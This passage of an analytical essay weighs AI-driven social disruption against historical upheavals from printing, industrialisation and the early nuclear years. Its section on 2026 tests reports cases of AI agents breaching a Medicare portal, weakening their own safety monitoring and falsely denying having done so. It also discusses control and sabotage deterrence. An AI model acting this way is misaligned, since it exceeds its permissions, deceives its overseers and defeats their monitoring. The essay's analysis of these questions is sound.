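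She doubts that a universal payment would solve the problem. A small one would not replace a consultant's salary, and one large enough to do so would leave nobody willing to clean hospitals. The second claim is too strong, because a cleaner who kept working would receive both the payment and the wage. Many people would still work less, and employers would have to raise pay, but some would stay. She prefers help aimed at the people displaced, but this requires officials to work out who lost a job because of AI. Amodei favours slowing the losses, for example through tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs and insurance for workers who have to take lower pay.

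None of this had happened on a large scale when Kinder wrote. Her research with the Yale Budget Lab found little sign of it in the overall figures, and she says her forecast is based on a mechanism rather than a measurement. Cheaper legal work might also increase demand for lawyers. Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* summarises the views of the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, who doesn't expect a permanent class of idle people but worries about the weak American safety net. According to Startup Fortune's *AI Won’t Steal Your Job Overnight, But It Will Reshape It* (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expect gradual change through 2029, which would give workers time to adapt. But 2029 is only three years away, and many degrees and apprenticeships take at least that long.

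### Losing a common way to check what is true

Societies settle many disputes by relying on sources that both sides accept, such as courts, official statistics, scientific journals and photographs. AI can weaken this arrangement in two opposite ways. People may believe false claims because AI-generated arguments for them are so persuasive, or they may stop trusting anything, including accurate warnings.

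MacAskill and Moorhouse trace the first problem to the money spent on persuasion. Governments and other groups spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda, and advertisers spend hundreds of billions online, so there is a large market for persuasive AI. Once arguments cost almost nothing to produce, anyone can have the equivalent of a team of skilled lawyers and lobbyists arguing for a false claim and tailoring the argument to each reader.

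The second problem is that anyone who knows AI can argue convincingly for anything has reason to resist all convincing arguments. Leaders might then ignore correct advice about a pandemic or a new weapon because a rival could have produced an equally fluent case for the opposite. An AI forecaster could earn trust through a record of accurate predictions, but such a record takes years to build, and in a chaotic era the questions would change before it was long enough.

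The evidence on persuasion is more encouraging than the theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. They also cite work suggesting that a model's persuasiveness grows only with the logarithm of its size, so each further gain requires a much larger model. They expect the overall effect of AI on reasoning to be good. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections has not materialised.

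People also tend to hold accurate beliefs where mistakes would hurt them, such as about which side of the road to drive on. They are more likely to be wrong about questions that are remote from daily life but matter a great deal collectively, such as whether an AI system is safe. The companies that build these systems hold much of the evidence on their safety, and outsiders already have to take a good deal on trust, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

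### Failures that spread

Risk analysts often divide a danger into four parts, an approach that *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* takes from climate science. In a hospital network that relies on AI, the hazard might be a faulty update to the model. The exposure is the number of hospitals that use the model, the vulnerability is their lack of paper records, and the response is how quickly staff can go back to working without it. Because the last three can vary between countries, the same update could be a nuisance in one and a disaster in another.

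AI can affect all four parts at once. When thousands of organisations use the same few models, one flaw appears in all of them on the same day. Agents that hold passwords to several systems can carry an error from one to the next, and they act faster than people can check their work. Hasty repairs add new faults, as some apparently did in November 2026. Organisations often have to turn to the same few specialists for help.

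A simple model shows why small increases in coupling matter. Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

failures in total, as long as R is below one. The total is two when R is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. At one or above, the average has no limit, and a cascade can continue until it runs out of things to break. A society could thus grow more fragile for years with little visible effect and then suffer a much larger breakdown from an ordinary fault.

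Nobody has measured R for an economy that runs on AI. AI would not necessarily raise it, because AI can also find faults early, write repairs and keep damaged services going. Whether R rises or falls depends partly on routine decisions, such as whether a hospital buys from a second supplier and practises working on paper in case its computers fail.

### Two tests from 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the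 incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, covered in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

These cases closely match the early part of Hobbhahn's scenario, in which agents interfere with their safeguards and companies keep using them because they are useful. The Medicare breach also shows that an agent can harm a foreign institution that never chose to use it, and that a government may learn of the harm months later.

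The cases don't show that the agents had plans of their own. OpenAI said that the October behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The 19 cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and the count doesn't include the total number of agent tasks. A company that hides its incidents would look safer than one that reports them. Most importantly for the idea of a chaotic era, none of these failures is known to have set off a series of others.

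The second test concerns governments. In June 2026, a presidential order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the US government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that this amounted to a licensing system.

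This episode partly contradicts the view that government is slow. Congress may need years to pass a law, but officials used powers they already had to remove two leading models from the market within days. The governments Hobbhahn describes have no such way to intervene quickly. Shortly before the withdrawal, Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but only for four named risks and with protection against arbitrary decisions. Export controls let officials act without first agreeing on such limits. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials still would not disclose details of the new arrangement.

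Improvising like this solves one problem of a chaotic era but worsens another, because companies and foreign customers can no longer predict which models will be available. The episode doesn't show whether the withdrawal prevented any harm, and it provides little evidence about harder cases, such as a model built abroad or one whose files anyone can already download.

### The case for slow change

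Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fast progress in AI need not bring fast change in society. They compare AI to electricity and divide its spread into four stages. Companies develop models and turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws then change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

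Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI abilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new breakthrough does not refute their view. They don't think recursive self-improvement would change much either, since an AI system cannot remove a legal or organisational obstacle by improving its own design. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), they still argued that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not.

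Their view is less reassuring than the word "normal" suggests, because they expect the social effects of AI to be hard to predict, even the effects of abilities that already exist. They mention that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. In the world they expect, events would therefore be hard to predict (the second mark of a chaotic era), but change would not be too fast for institutions (the first). They conclude that societies should become more resilient instead of trying to foresee and prevent every harm.

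One reply is that AI is spreading faster than they suppose. In Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), the MIT economist David Autor says that at least half of workers already use AI in their jobs, many without their employer's knowledge. But asking a chatbot for help with a letter is a much smaller change than reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's more powerful "thinking" models for nearly a year, until OpenAI began switching users to them automatically. Autor's figure shows that the third stage can be quick, but not whether the fourth will be.

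AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a more basic objection. Its forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that present estimates of its limits no longer apply. This forecast cannot be tested in advance. In the two camps' joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, one side expects a radical transformation within a decade and the other expects gradual growth from year to year. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong.

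A third reply does not depend on superintelligence. The speed limits apply to uses that need many people's consent, as most beneficial uses do. A hospital has to buy an AI system, train its staff and satisfy a regulator, but a criminal who uses AI to attack that hospital needs nobody's permission. The Australian government did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for one of them to enter its portal. AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason not to expect sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason not to expect misuse, accidents or a race between developers.

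Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, and that controlling AI does not require solving alignment and is not especially hard. The October incidents make the last claim harder to accept, because the agents weakened the monitoring that such control depends on. Still, the damage so far has been small, as their view predicts.

### Catastrophe without chaos

Slow change could also end badly, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill these roles, that need weakens, and so does ordinary people's influence over the institutions they live under.

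People could hand more and more decisions to AI without anyone planning the overall shift. For example, a company lets AI make its purchasing decisions because the AI does it better, and competitors who refuse to do the same lose money. A ministry then uses AI to draft rules because the economy has become too complicated for its staff. Each step is voluntary and probably looks like an improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse include this argument among their competitive pressures and add that the process could continue whether or not it makes people better off.

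The usual objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could use them to reverse the process if they disliked it. This protects people while courts, police forces and armies depend on humans who might refuse an unjust order, but the protection weakens once those institutions can run without them. Another objection is that well-aligned AI would obey someone, so power would pass to the people who own AI rather than to AI itself. This may be right, but it would not help most people much.

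Gradual disempowerment would have none of the three marks of a chaotic era. Change could be slow and each step predictable, and no failure would have to cause another. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats stability among rival powers and meaningful human control over events as separate requirements that depend on each other. Stability gives people time to build institutions that keep them in charge, but doesn't guarantee that they will. A country could hand over its decisions to AI across 40 calm years, and stockpiles and emergency plans would not prevent it.

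## What printing and industrialisation did to social order

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that modern societies are stable but that modernising destabilises them. In his view, schools, cities and newspapers raise people's demands quickly, while the parties, courts and assemblies that could meet those demands grow slowly. American policymakers at the time largely assumed the opposite, that economic development would calm poor countries. Huntington's claim is close to the first mark of a chaotic era, which is change that happens faster than institutions can adapt.

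### Huntington's thesis as a testable claim

Huntington summarised the mechanism in three ratios:

social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration

social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Social mobilisation is people's exposure to new ideas and ways of life. Mobility opportunities are chances to get ahead by changing job, place or rank, and institutionalisation is the strength and adaptability of a country's political bodies. Nobody can measure all of these on one scale, so the ratios can't be calculated and are only a rough guide. But they show that frustrated people may stay out of politics if they can find better work elsewhere, and that a surge of political demands may pass peacefully if a parliament or party can handle it.

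The supporting data came mainly from the 1950s and 1960s. Of 23 countries in which between 25% and 60% of people could read, 22 were unstable, compared with half of the six least literate countries and about a fifth of the 23 most literate. The speed of social change also seemed to matter. Across 67 countries, the pace of change in schooling, city growth, infant mortality and similar measures had a correlation of about 0.65 with political instability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By contrast, the correlation between economic growth and deaths from political violence was close to zero among 34 of the less wealthy countries.

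These correlations do not establish causes. Many of the fast-changing countries had only recently become independent, and Huntington himself thought colonial rule and ethnic divisions predicted violence better than poverty did. It is also too easy to call a country's institutions weak after they have collapsed. Huntington ranked the Soviet Union with the United States and Britain in political development 23 years before it collapsed. In a 2006 foreword to the book, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote that much of the world had become calmer since 1968, which suggests that the instability was partly a passing stage.

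A testable version of the thesis makes two predictions. Places a new technology reaches early should see more upheaval than similar places it reaches late. The same technology should also cause less upheaval where people have other ways to earn a living or to be heard. Economic historians have evidence on both predictions from the first century of printing and from industrial Britain.

### Printing and the Reformation

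Johannes Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, 60 of the continent's 100 largest cities had a press. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, repeats an estimate that these presses had produced nearly eight million books by then. Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, puts the figure at about 20 million, followed by almost 200 million in the next century. The price of a book fell by around 85%, partly because paper and ink became cheaper.

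The Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers. Its orders included indulgences, documents that promised relief from punishment for sin. In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg, attacked the trade in indulgences, and printers in several cities soon published his theses. By 1520, 30 of his works had sold more than 300,000 copies in total. A typical Reformation pamphlet had about eight pages, so it was cheap, easy to hide and short enough to read aloud. Transport was expensive and copyright did not exist, so texts spread mostly because printers in one city copied those from another. People who lived near a press therefore had much better access to them.

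The economist Jared Rubin tested whether this access mattered by recording which cities in western and central Europe had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In a raw comparison, cities with a press were if anything less likely to become Protestant. But printers tended to settle in large cities with bishops and universities, where the Church was strong. Rubin adjusted for these and other differences, such as trade links, political independence and distance from Wittenberg. He then found that cities with a press were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. He found no clear effect by 1530.

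That pattern is odd, because pamphlets should have mattered most at the start. Rubin suspected that printers had also chosen cities for reasons missing from his data, such as existing literacy. He therefore looked for a factor that influenced where printers settled but had no direct effect on religion, and chose distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's former assistants and partners kept the alloy for metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from the city as they moved. Using only the differences in printing that this distance predicts, Rubin estimated that an early press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 points in 1560 and 29 points in 1600. The 2014 version of *Printing and Protestants* gives the last figure as a minimum.

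An effect of 52 percentage points would raise a city's chance of becoming Protestant from, say, 20% to 72%. For 1560, the second method gives more than four times the effect of the first. Rubin thinks the first method missed most of the effect because cities full of literate churchmen attracted presses but resisted reform. The second method is right only if being near Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing. He found no link between distance from Mainz and city growth or the presence of a bishop, which supports that assumption, but nobody can rule out every other influence. One of his alternative calculations gives a negative, though statistically unclear, effect for 1600. An early press probably helped the Reformation spread in its first decades, but by how much remains very uncertain.

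The prediction about institutions also has some support. Of the empire's 65 self-governing cities, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time. In several of them, such as Strasbourg and Ulm, the city council took charge and brought in reforming preachers. A city with a working council could change its religion without a civil war. This was much harder for the empire as a whole. Its princes agreed on a religious settlement only in 1555, after a war, and the settlement broke down in 1618.

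### From the press to the wars of religion

The evidence that the press caused the wars of religion, which killed millions of people in France, the Low Countries and Germany between the 1560s and 1648, is weaker. Rubin's figures cover which cities changed religion, and he made no estimate for wars. The timing fits badly, because the effect of an early press was already shrinking by 1600 and the most destructive war began in 1618. The geography does not fit well either, because printing grew quickly in Italy as well as in Germany, but Italy stayed Catholic and had no such war. Religious war also did not require printing, since the followers of the Czech reformer Jan Hus fought off several crusades a generation before Gutenberg.

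Some historians dispute even the link between printing and the Reformation. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin celebrated the importance of printing in *The Coming of the Book*, but thought it ridiculous to call the Reformation the child of the press. In *Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall accept that printed books were crucial in Germany in Luther's early years, but question assumptions that others have based on the German case. Politics explains much of what happened elsewhere. Henry VIII broke with Rome partly for dynastic reasons, and Dutch Protestantism grew together with a revolt against Spanish rule. The press probably made the religious split wider and harder to suppress, while princes and their armies decided whether it led to war.

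Most of this change was slow. Luther's theses came 67 years after the first press, by which time printing had become an ordinary trade. The religious challenge then spread much faster than the Church could respond. The Church's reforming council at Trent did not open until 1545, 28 years after the theses.

Hardly anyone could have prevented the upheaval that followed printing. Gutenberg's circle lost its monopoly after about a decade, many universities were outside Church control, and a printer expelled from one city could set up in another. Rulers could sometimes keep Protestantism out, but it took brutal repression. In the Low Countries, the Habsburg authorities burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555 and still lost the northern half of the region.

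Most of those who died in the wars were ordinary people, many of them killed by the hunger and disease that armies brought. Later generations had cheaper books, wider literacy and, after 1648, a more durable peace between Catholic and Protestant states. That peace came 131 years after Luther's theses, so nobody who saw the upheaval begin lived to benefit from it.

### Slow wages in industrial Britain

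Industrialisation is the better documented of the two cases. In 1845 Friedrich Engels complained that British industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen largely agreed with him. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while the average real wage (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

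Allen explains both periods with one model. New technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose. Owners reinvested part of these profits in more machines and buildings. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with the demand for capital, so wages began to rise with productivity and the pause ended. On this account, the inequality helped to finance industrialisation.

Nicholas Crafts challenged the figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). The table gives the main estimates he discusses.

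| Growth in Britain, 1780–1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, according to Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, from newer national accounts | 38% |
| Real wage, Charles Feinstein's series | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

The pause is clear in Feinstein's wage series and almost disappears in Humphries and Weisdorf's. If Clark's series is right, wages grew faster than output. One reason for the disagreement is that historians often know what people earned in a day but not how many days they worked. *Unreal wages* avoids this problem by using the wages of men hired by the year. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher series to Feinstein's.

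His larger objection is about how workers and owners divided the country's income. Allen found that labour's share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. Crafts replies that the calculation should compare wages with the prices of what workers made, not what they bought. British manufactures such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper, so an employer's wage bill could grow when measured in cloth even if a worker's pay bought little more food. On Crafts's figures, labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and profits gained at the expense of landowners' rents.

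Population growth may explain much of the delay in wages rising. Britain's population grew by about 1.1% a year between 1770 and 1820, three times as fast as before. Crafts calculates that in earlier times growth at that rate would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also attributes the pause to population growth. The average worker probably gained little before 1840, but it is much less clear that machines were the reason.

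### Spinners and weavers

National averages hide what happened to the workers replaced by machines. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compares two groups of cotton workers, the spinners, whose work was mechanised first, and the weavers. Turning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took 2,000 hours of labour in 1780 and 300 by about 1795, yet organised attacks on spinning machines stopped after 1779. Cheap yarn had created so much work for weavers, who still used hand looms at home, that displaced spinners could join them.

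When power looms spread, the weavers had no similar trade to enter. Their average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and its buying power fell by more than half. Spinning changed very quickly but caused less lasting trouble, because spinners could move into other work. This contrast fits Huntington's point about mobility better than his point about speed.

Power looms cannot explain the whole fall in pay. Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, compared with about 240,000 hand-loom weavers, whose number was still rising. Pay also fell because weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. Acemoglu and Johnson probably overstate the looms' effect before 1820, though the looms did great damage afterwards.

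The weavers also had few lawful ways to defend themselves. They could not bargain collectively, and fewer than a tenth of British men could vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform. The authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

The Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) retells the weavers' story as a lesson for the present, but Crafts considers the industrial revolution a poor precedent for the fear that AI will shift income from workers to owners. Both views can be right, because a single trade can collapse while labour's share of national income hardly changes.

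### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence that a machine caused disorder comes from rural England. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studies the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on machines. Threshing, or separating grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. With a horse-powered threshing machine, one worker could do the work of five.

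Caprettini and Voth searched farm advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and a set of agricultural surveys for machines, then compared the locations of machines and riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. This comparison could understate the effect, because farmers who feared riots may have avoided machines. One Oxfordshire farmer had so many labourers to employ that he made them dig with spades instead of using a plough.

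Caprettini and Voth got round this problem by comparing parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Both kinds of parish had been about equally peaceful before 1830. They estimated that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, based on the differences in machine numbers that soil predicts.

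The figure of 6.5 riots per machine is hard to take literally. The data contain about 600 machines, which would imply some 3,900 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. Most machines also never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and newspaper advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the records caught one machine in nine everywhere, 6.5 riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine. Even so, the soil evidence makes it hard to argue that the machines merely happened to be where the riots were.

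Opportunities elsewhere again mattered. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes close to a manufacturing town as in more distant ones, presumably because labourers could leave. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. These are simple correlations, but they agree with Huntington's thesis.

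Machines were only one of several causes of the riots. The harvest had been poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, telling the American Economic Association that someone will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry.

### How the instability ended

Army units put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government commuted most of them but shipped hundreds of labourers to Australia as convicts.

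Political reform followed quickly. The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats in Parliament to growing industrial towns and the vote to more middle-class men. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues include the Act among cases where a credible threat of revolution led to democratic reform. The rioters gained little. Most labourers still could not vote, and in 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

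Wages took much longer to rise, and Acemoglu and Johnson think workers shared widely in the new prosperity only after about 1850. A weaver who was 20 when pay began to collapse in 1806 would have been 64 by then. Migration also relieved the pressure. Many labourers moved to the towns, and over the century millions left the British Isles for North America and Australasia, often for land that settlers had taken from its inhabitants.

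Britain could hardly have avoided industrialisation once competing firms had the machines, but Parliament could have made the transition less cruel by letting workers organise and vote earlier. Some of those who suffered most had no connection with British politics. The American cotton crop, which supplied many of the mills, depended on the labour of enslaved people and grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821.

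### Limits of the analogy

Surviving two upheavals is weak evidence that people would survive a third. If each had a 50% chance of destroying civilisation, civilisation would still survive both a quarter of the time. The facts of each case are also disputed. Economists disagree about whether British wages rose by 12% or 46% over 60 years, even though Parliament repeatedly investigated working conditions at the time.

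Writers choose printing and industrialisation because they are famous, and they are famous partly because so much turmoil followed. Spectacles and sewing machines also changed many lives, but they get less attention because less turmoil followed them. Judging only from famous technologies therefore exaggerates how often new technology brings disorder.

Survivorship bias distorts the evidence in the opposite direction. Nobody can look back on an upheaval that killed everyone, so our history would contain no human extinction however high the risk had been. Survivors' descendants have also written most accounts of smaller disasters. While printers were spreading Luther's pamphlets, conquest and European diseases were destroying whole societies in the Americas, and few of their members could record what happened to them.

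Both changes took decades, and faster ones might have gone worse. Andrew Meikle invented his threshing machine in 1786, 44 years before the riots. At the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from AI, a century of progress in a decade, the gap would be less than five years. Huntington cites an estimate that England took 183 years to consolidate a modernising leadership, compared with an average of 29 for countries that began in the early twentieth century and had finished by the 1960s. He thought the later countries had more trouble partly because they faced all at once the problems that Europe had mostly dealt with one at a time.

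Britain's recovery also depended on employers continuing to need workers. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, in a letter that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that the demand would vanish if machines could do all the work. Looms and threshing machines were far from able to do that. If AI could, further investment might never raise wages as it does in Allen's model.

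The worst possible outcome was also less severe. Pamphlets could help to divide a continent and power looms could ruin a trade, but neither gave anyone the means to end humanity. No government had a weapon that might do so until the nuclear age.

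## Sudden shifts of power and the early nuclear years

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and both governments knew this would change the balance of power. Political scientists have a theory of why such an expected change can lead to war even if neither side wants one, and some writers apply it to a race for superintelligence.

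### The commitment problem

War destroys so much that two governments able to foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that governments bluff about their strength. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that would suit both sides fails because one side cannot guarantee that it will keep the bargain once it becomes stronger.

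Suppose a rising state promises a declining one a permanent fair share of some disputed territory. In ten years the rising state will be strong enough to demand more, and no court can hold it to its word. The declining state can see this coming, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that it may fear the peace it will have to accept later even if it expects no attack. War can therefore break out even when the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly.

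Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where it competed with Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

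### Why speed matters

Powell (2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts far enough and fast enough. In a simple example, two states divide something worth 1 a year for 11 years. A war would settle the division for all 11 years, but each side would lose 0.5 by fighting. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now, so war is worth 11 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 5.0 to it.

If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 10% within a year, the most it can get from peace is the whole of this year's stake, worth 1, plus whatever the rising state leaves it later. Ten years' worth will then remain, and the rising state could expect 10 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 8.5 from fighting for it. The rising state will not settle for less than that, whatever it promised earlier, so it can credibly leave only 1.5. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.5 to the declining state, so it fights, even though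 the war destroys value that the two could have shared.

If the same fall takes ten years, at four percentage points a year, the declining state still has a 46% chance of winning a war after the first year. The rising state could then expect only 10 × 0.54 − 0.5 = 4.9 from war, so it can leave the declining state 5.1. Adding this year's stake makes peace worth up to 6.1 to the declining state, so a peaceful bargain is possible.

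| Time taken to fall from 50% to 10% | Most that peace can give the declining state | Value of war now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 5.0 | War |
| 2 years | 3.4 | 5.0 | War |
| 3 years | 4.3 | 5.0 | War |
| 4 years | 5.1 | 5.0 | A bargain exists |
| 10 years | 6.1 | 5.0 | A bargain exists |

For falls that take several years, the limit on peace comes from the year in which the rising state could gain most by fighting.

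Powell puts the rule in general terms. Let M be what the rising state can secure for itself by fighting. Peace fails if

M(next year) − M(now) > the value that war would destroy,

ignoring any discount for the future. In the one-year case M jumps from 5.0 to 8.5, an increase of 3.5, while war would destroy only 1.0, the two sides' costs together.

The result also depends on the cost of war and on how sure the declining state is that its position will worsen, both of which mattered in the 1940s and matter for AI. If war cost each side more than 1.75 instead of 0.5, a bargain would exist even for the one-year fall. A declining state that thought its position might not worsen at all would fight only if it put the chance of the sudden fall above 37.5%.

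Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid economic shifts in power are exceedingly rare, so few historical cases directly test their theory. Such shifts could become much more common if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a century of technological progress happens in a decade.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the same fear. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because the system would endanger that power whether the rival kept control of it or lost it.

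*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes turning this impulse into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side warns that it will disable any attempt by the other to gain sole control of superintelligence. The sabotage could begin with secretly spoiling a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. If the threat is believable, neither side makes the attempt and neither has to carry out the threat. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with rivals.

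A deterrent needs a line that both sides can recognise. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems, a stage he expects to last for months and be visible from outside. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to such research, objects that companies automate research gradually, so no single step seems to justify a war. Developers can also improve a finished model in ways they did not foresee when they trained it. OpenAI's estimated success rate on some research tasks doubled in 2026, for instance, but nobody could name the week in which this became a threat to China.

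Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat works only if a government can already tell when its rival has crossed the line. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises the same objection.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND adds that uncertainty would make both sides jumpy. He argues that neither could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that each would study the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity. He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to do so.

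Sabotage might also achieve only a delay. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected just 11% of those it could have reached, and that developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. A delay still has some value in the bargaining example, where stretching the fall from three years to four makes peace possible. But the attacks would have to stay limited. If developers learned to resist sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would be left, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider dangerously unstable.

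Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by arguing that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to organise the threat and add stabilising measures. That is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't supply the missing threshold.

### Would AI shift power that far?

Fearon is sceptical of the fear of war over AI, although his theory seems to support it. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a much more capable AI would probably not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI produced a perfect missile shield, the weaker state could smuggle warheads into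 its enemy's cities. On this view, the declining side never becomes helpless and war stays extremely destructive, so attacking early would be a mistake.

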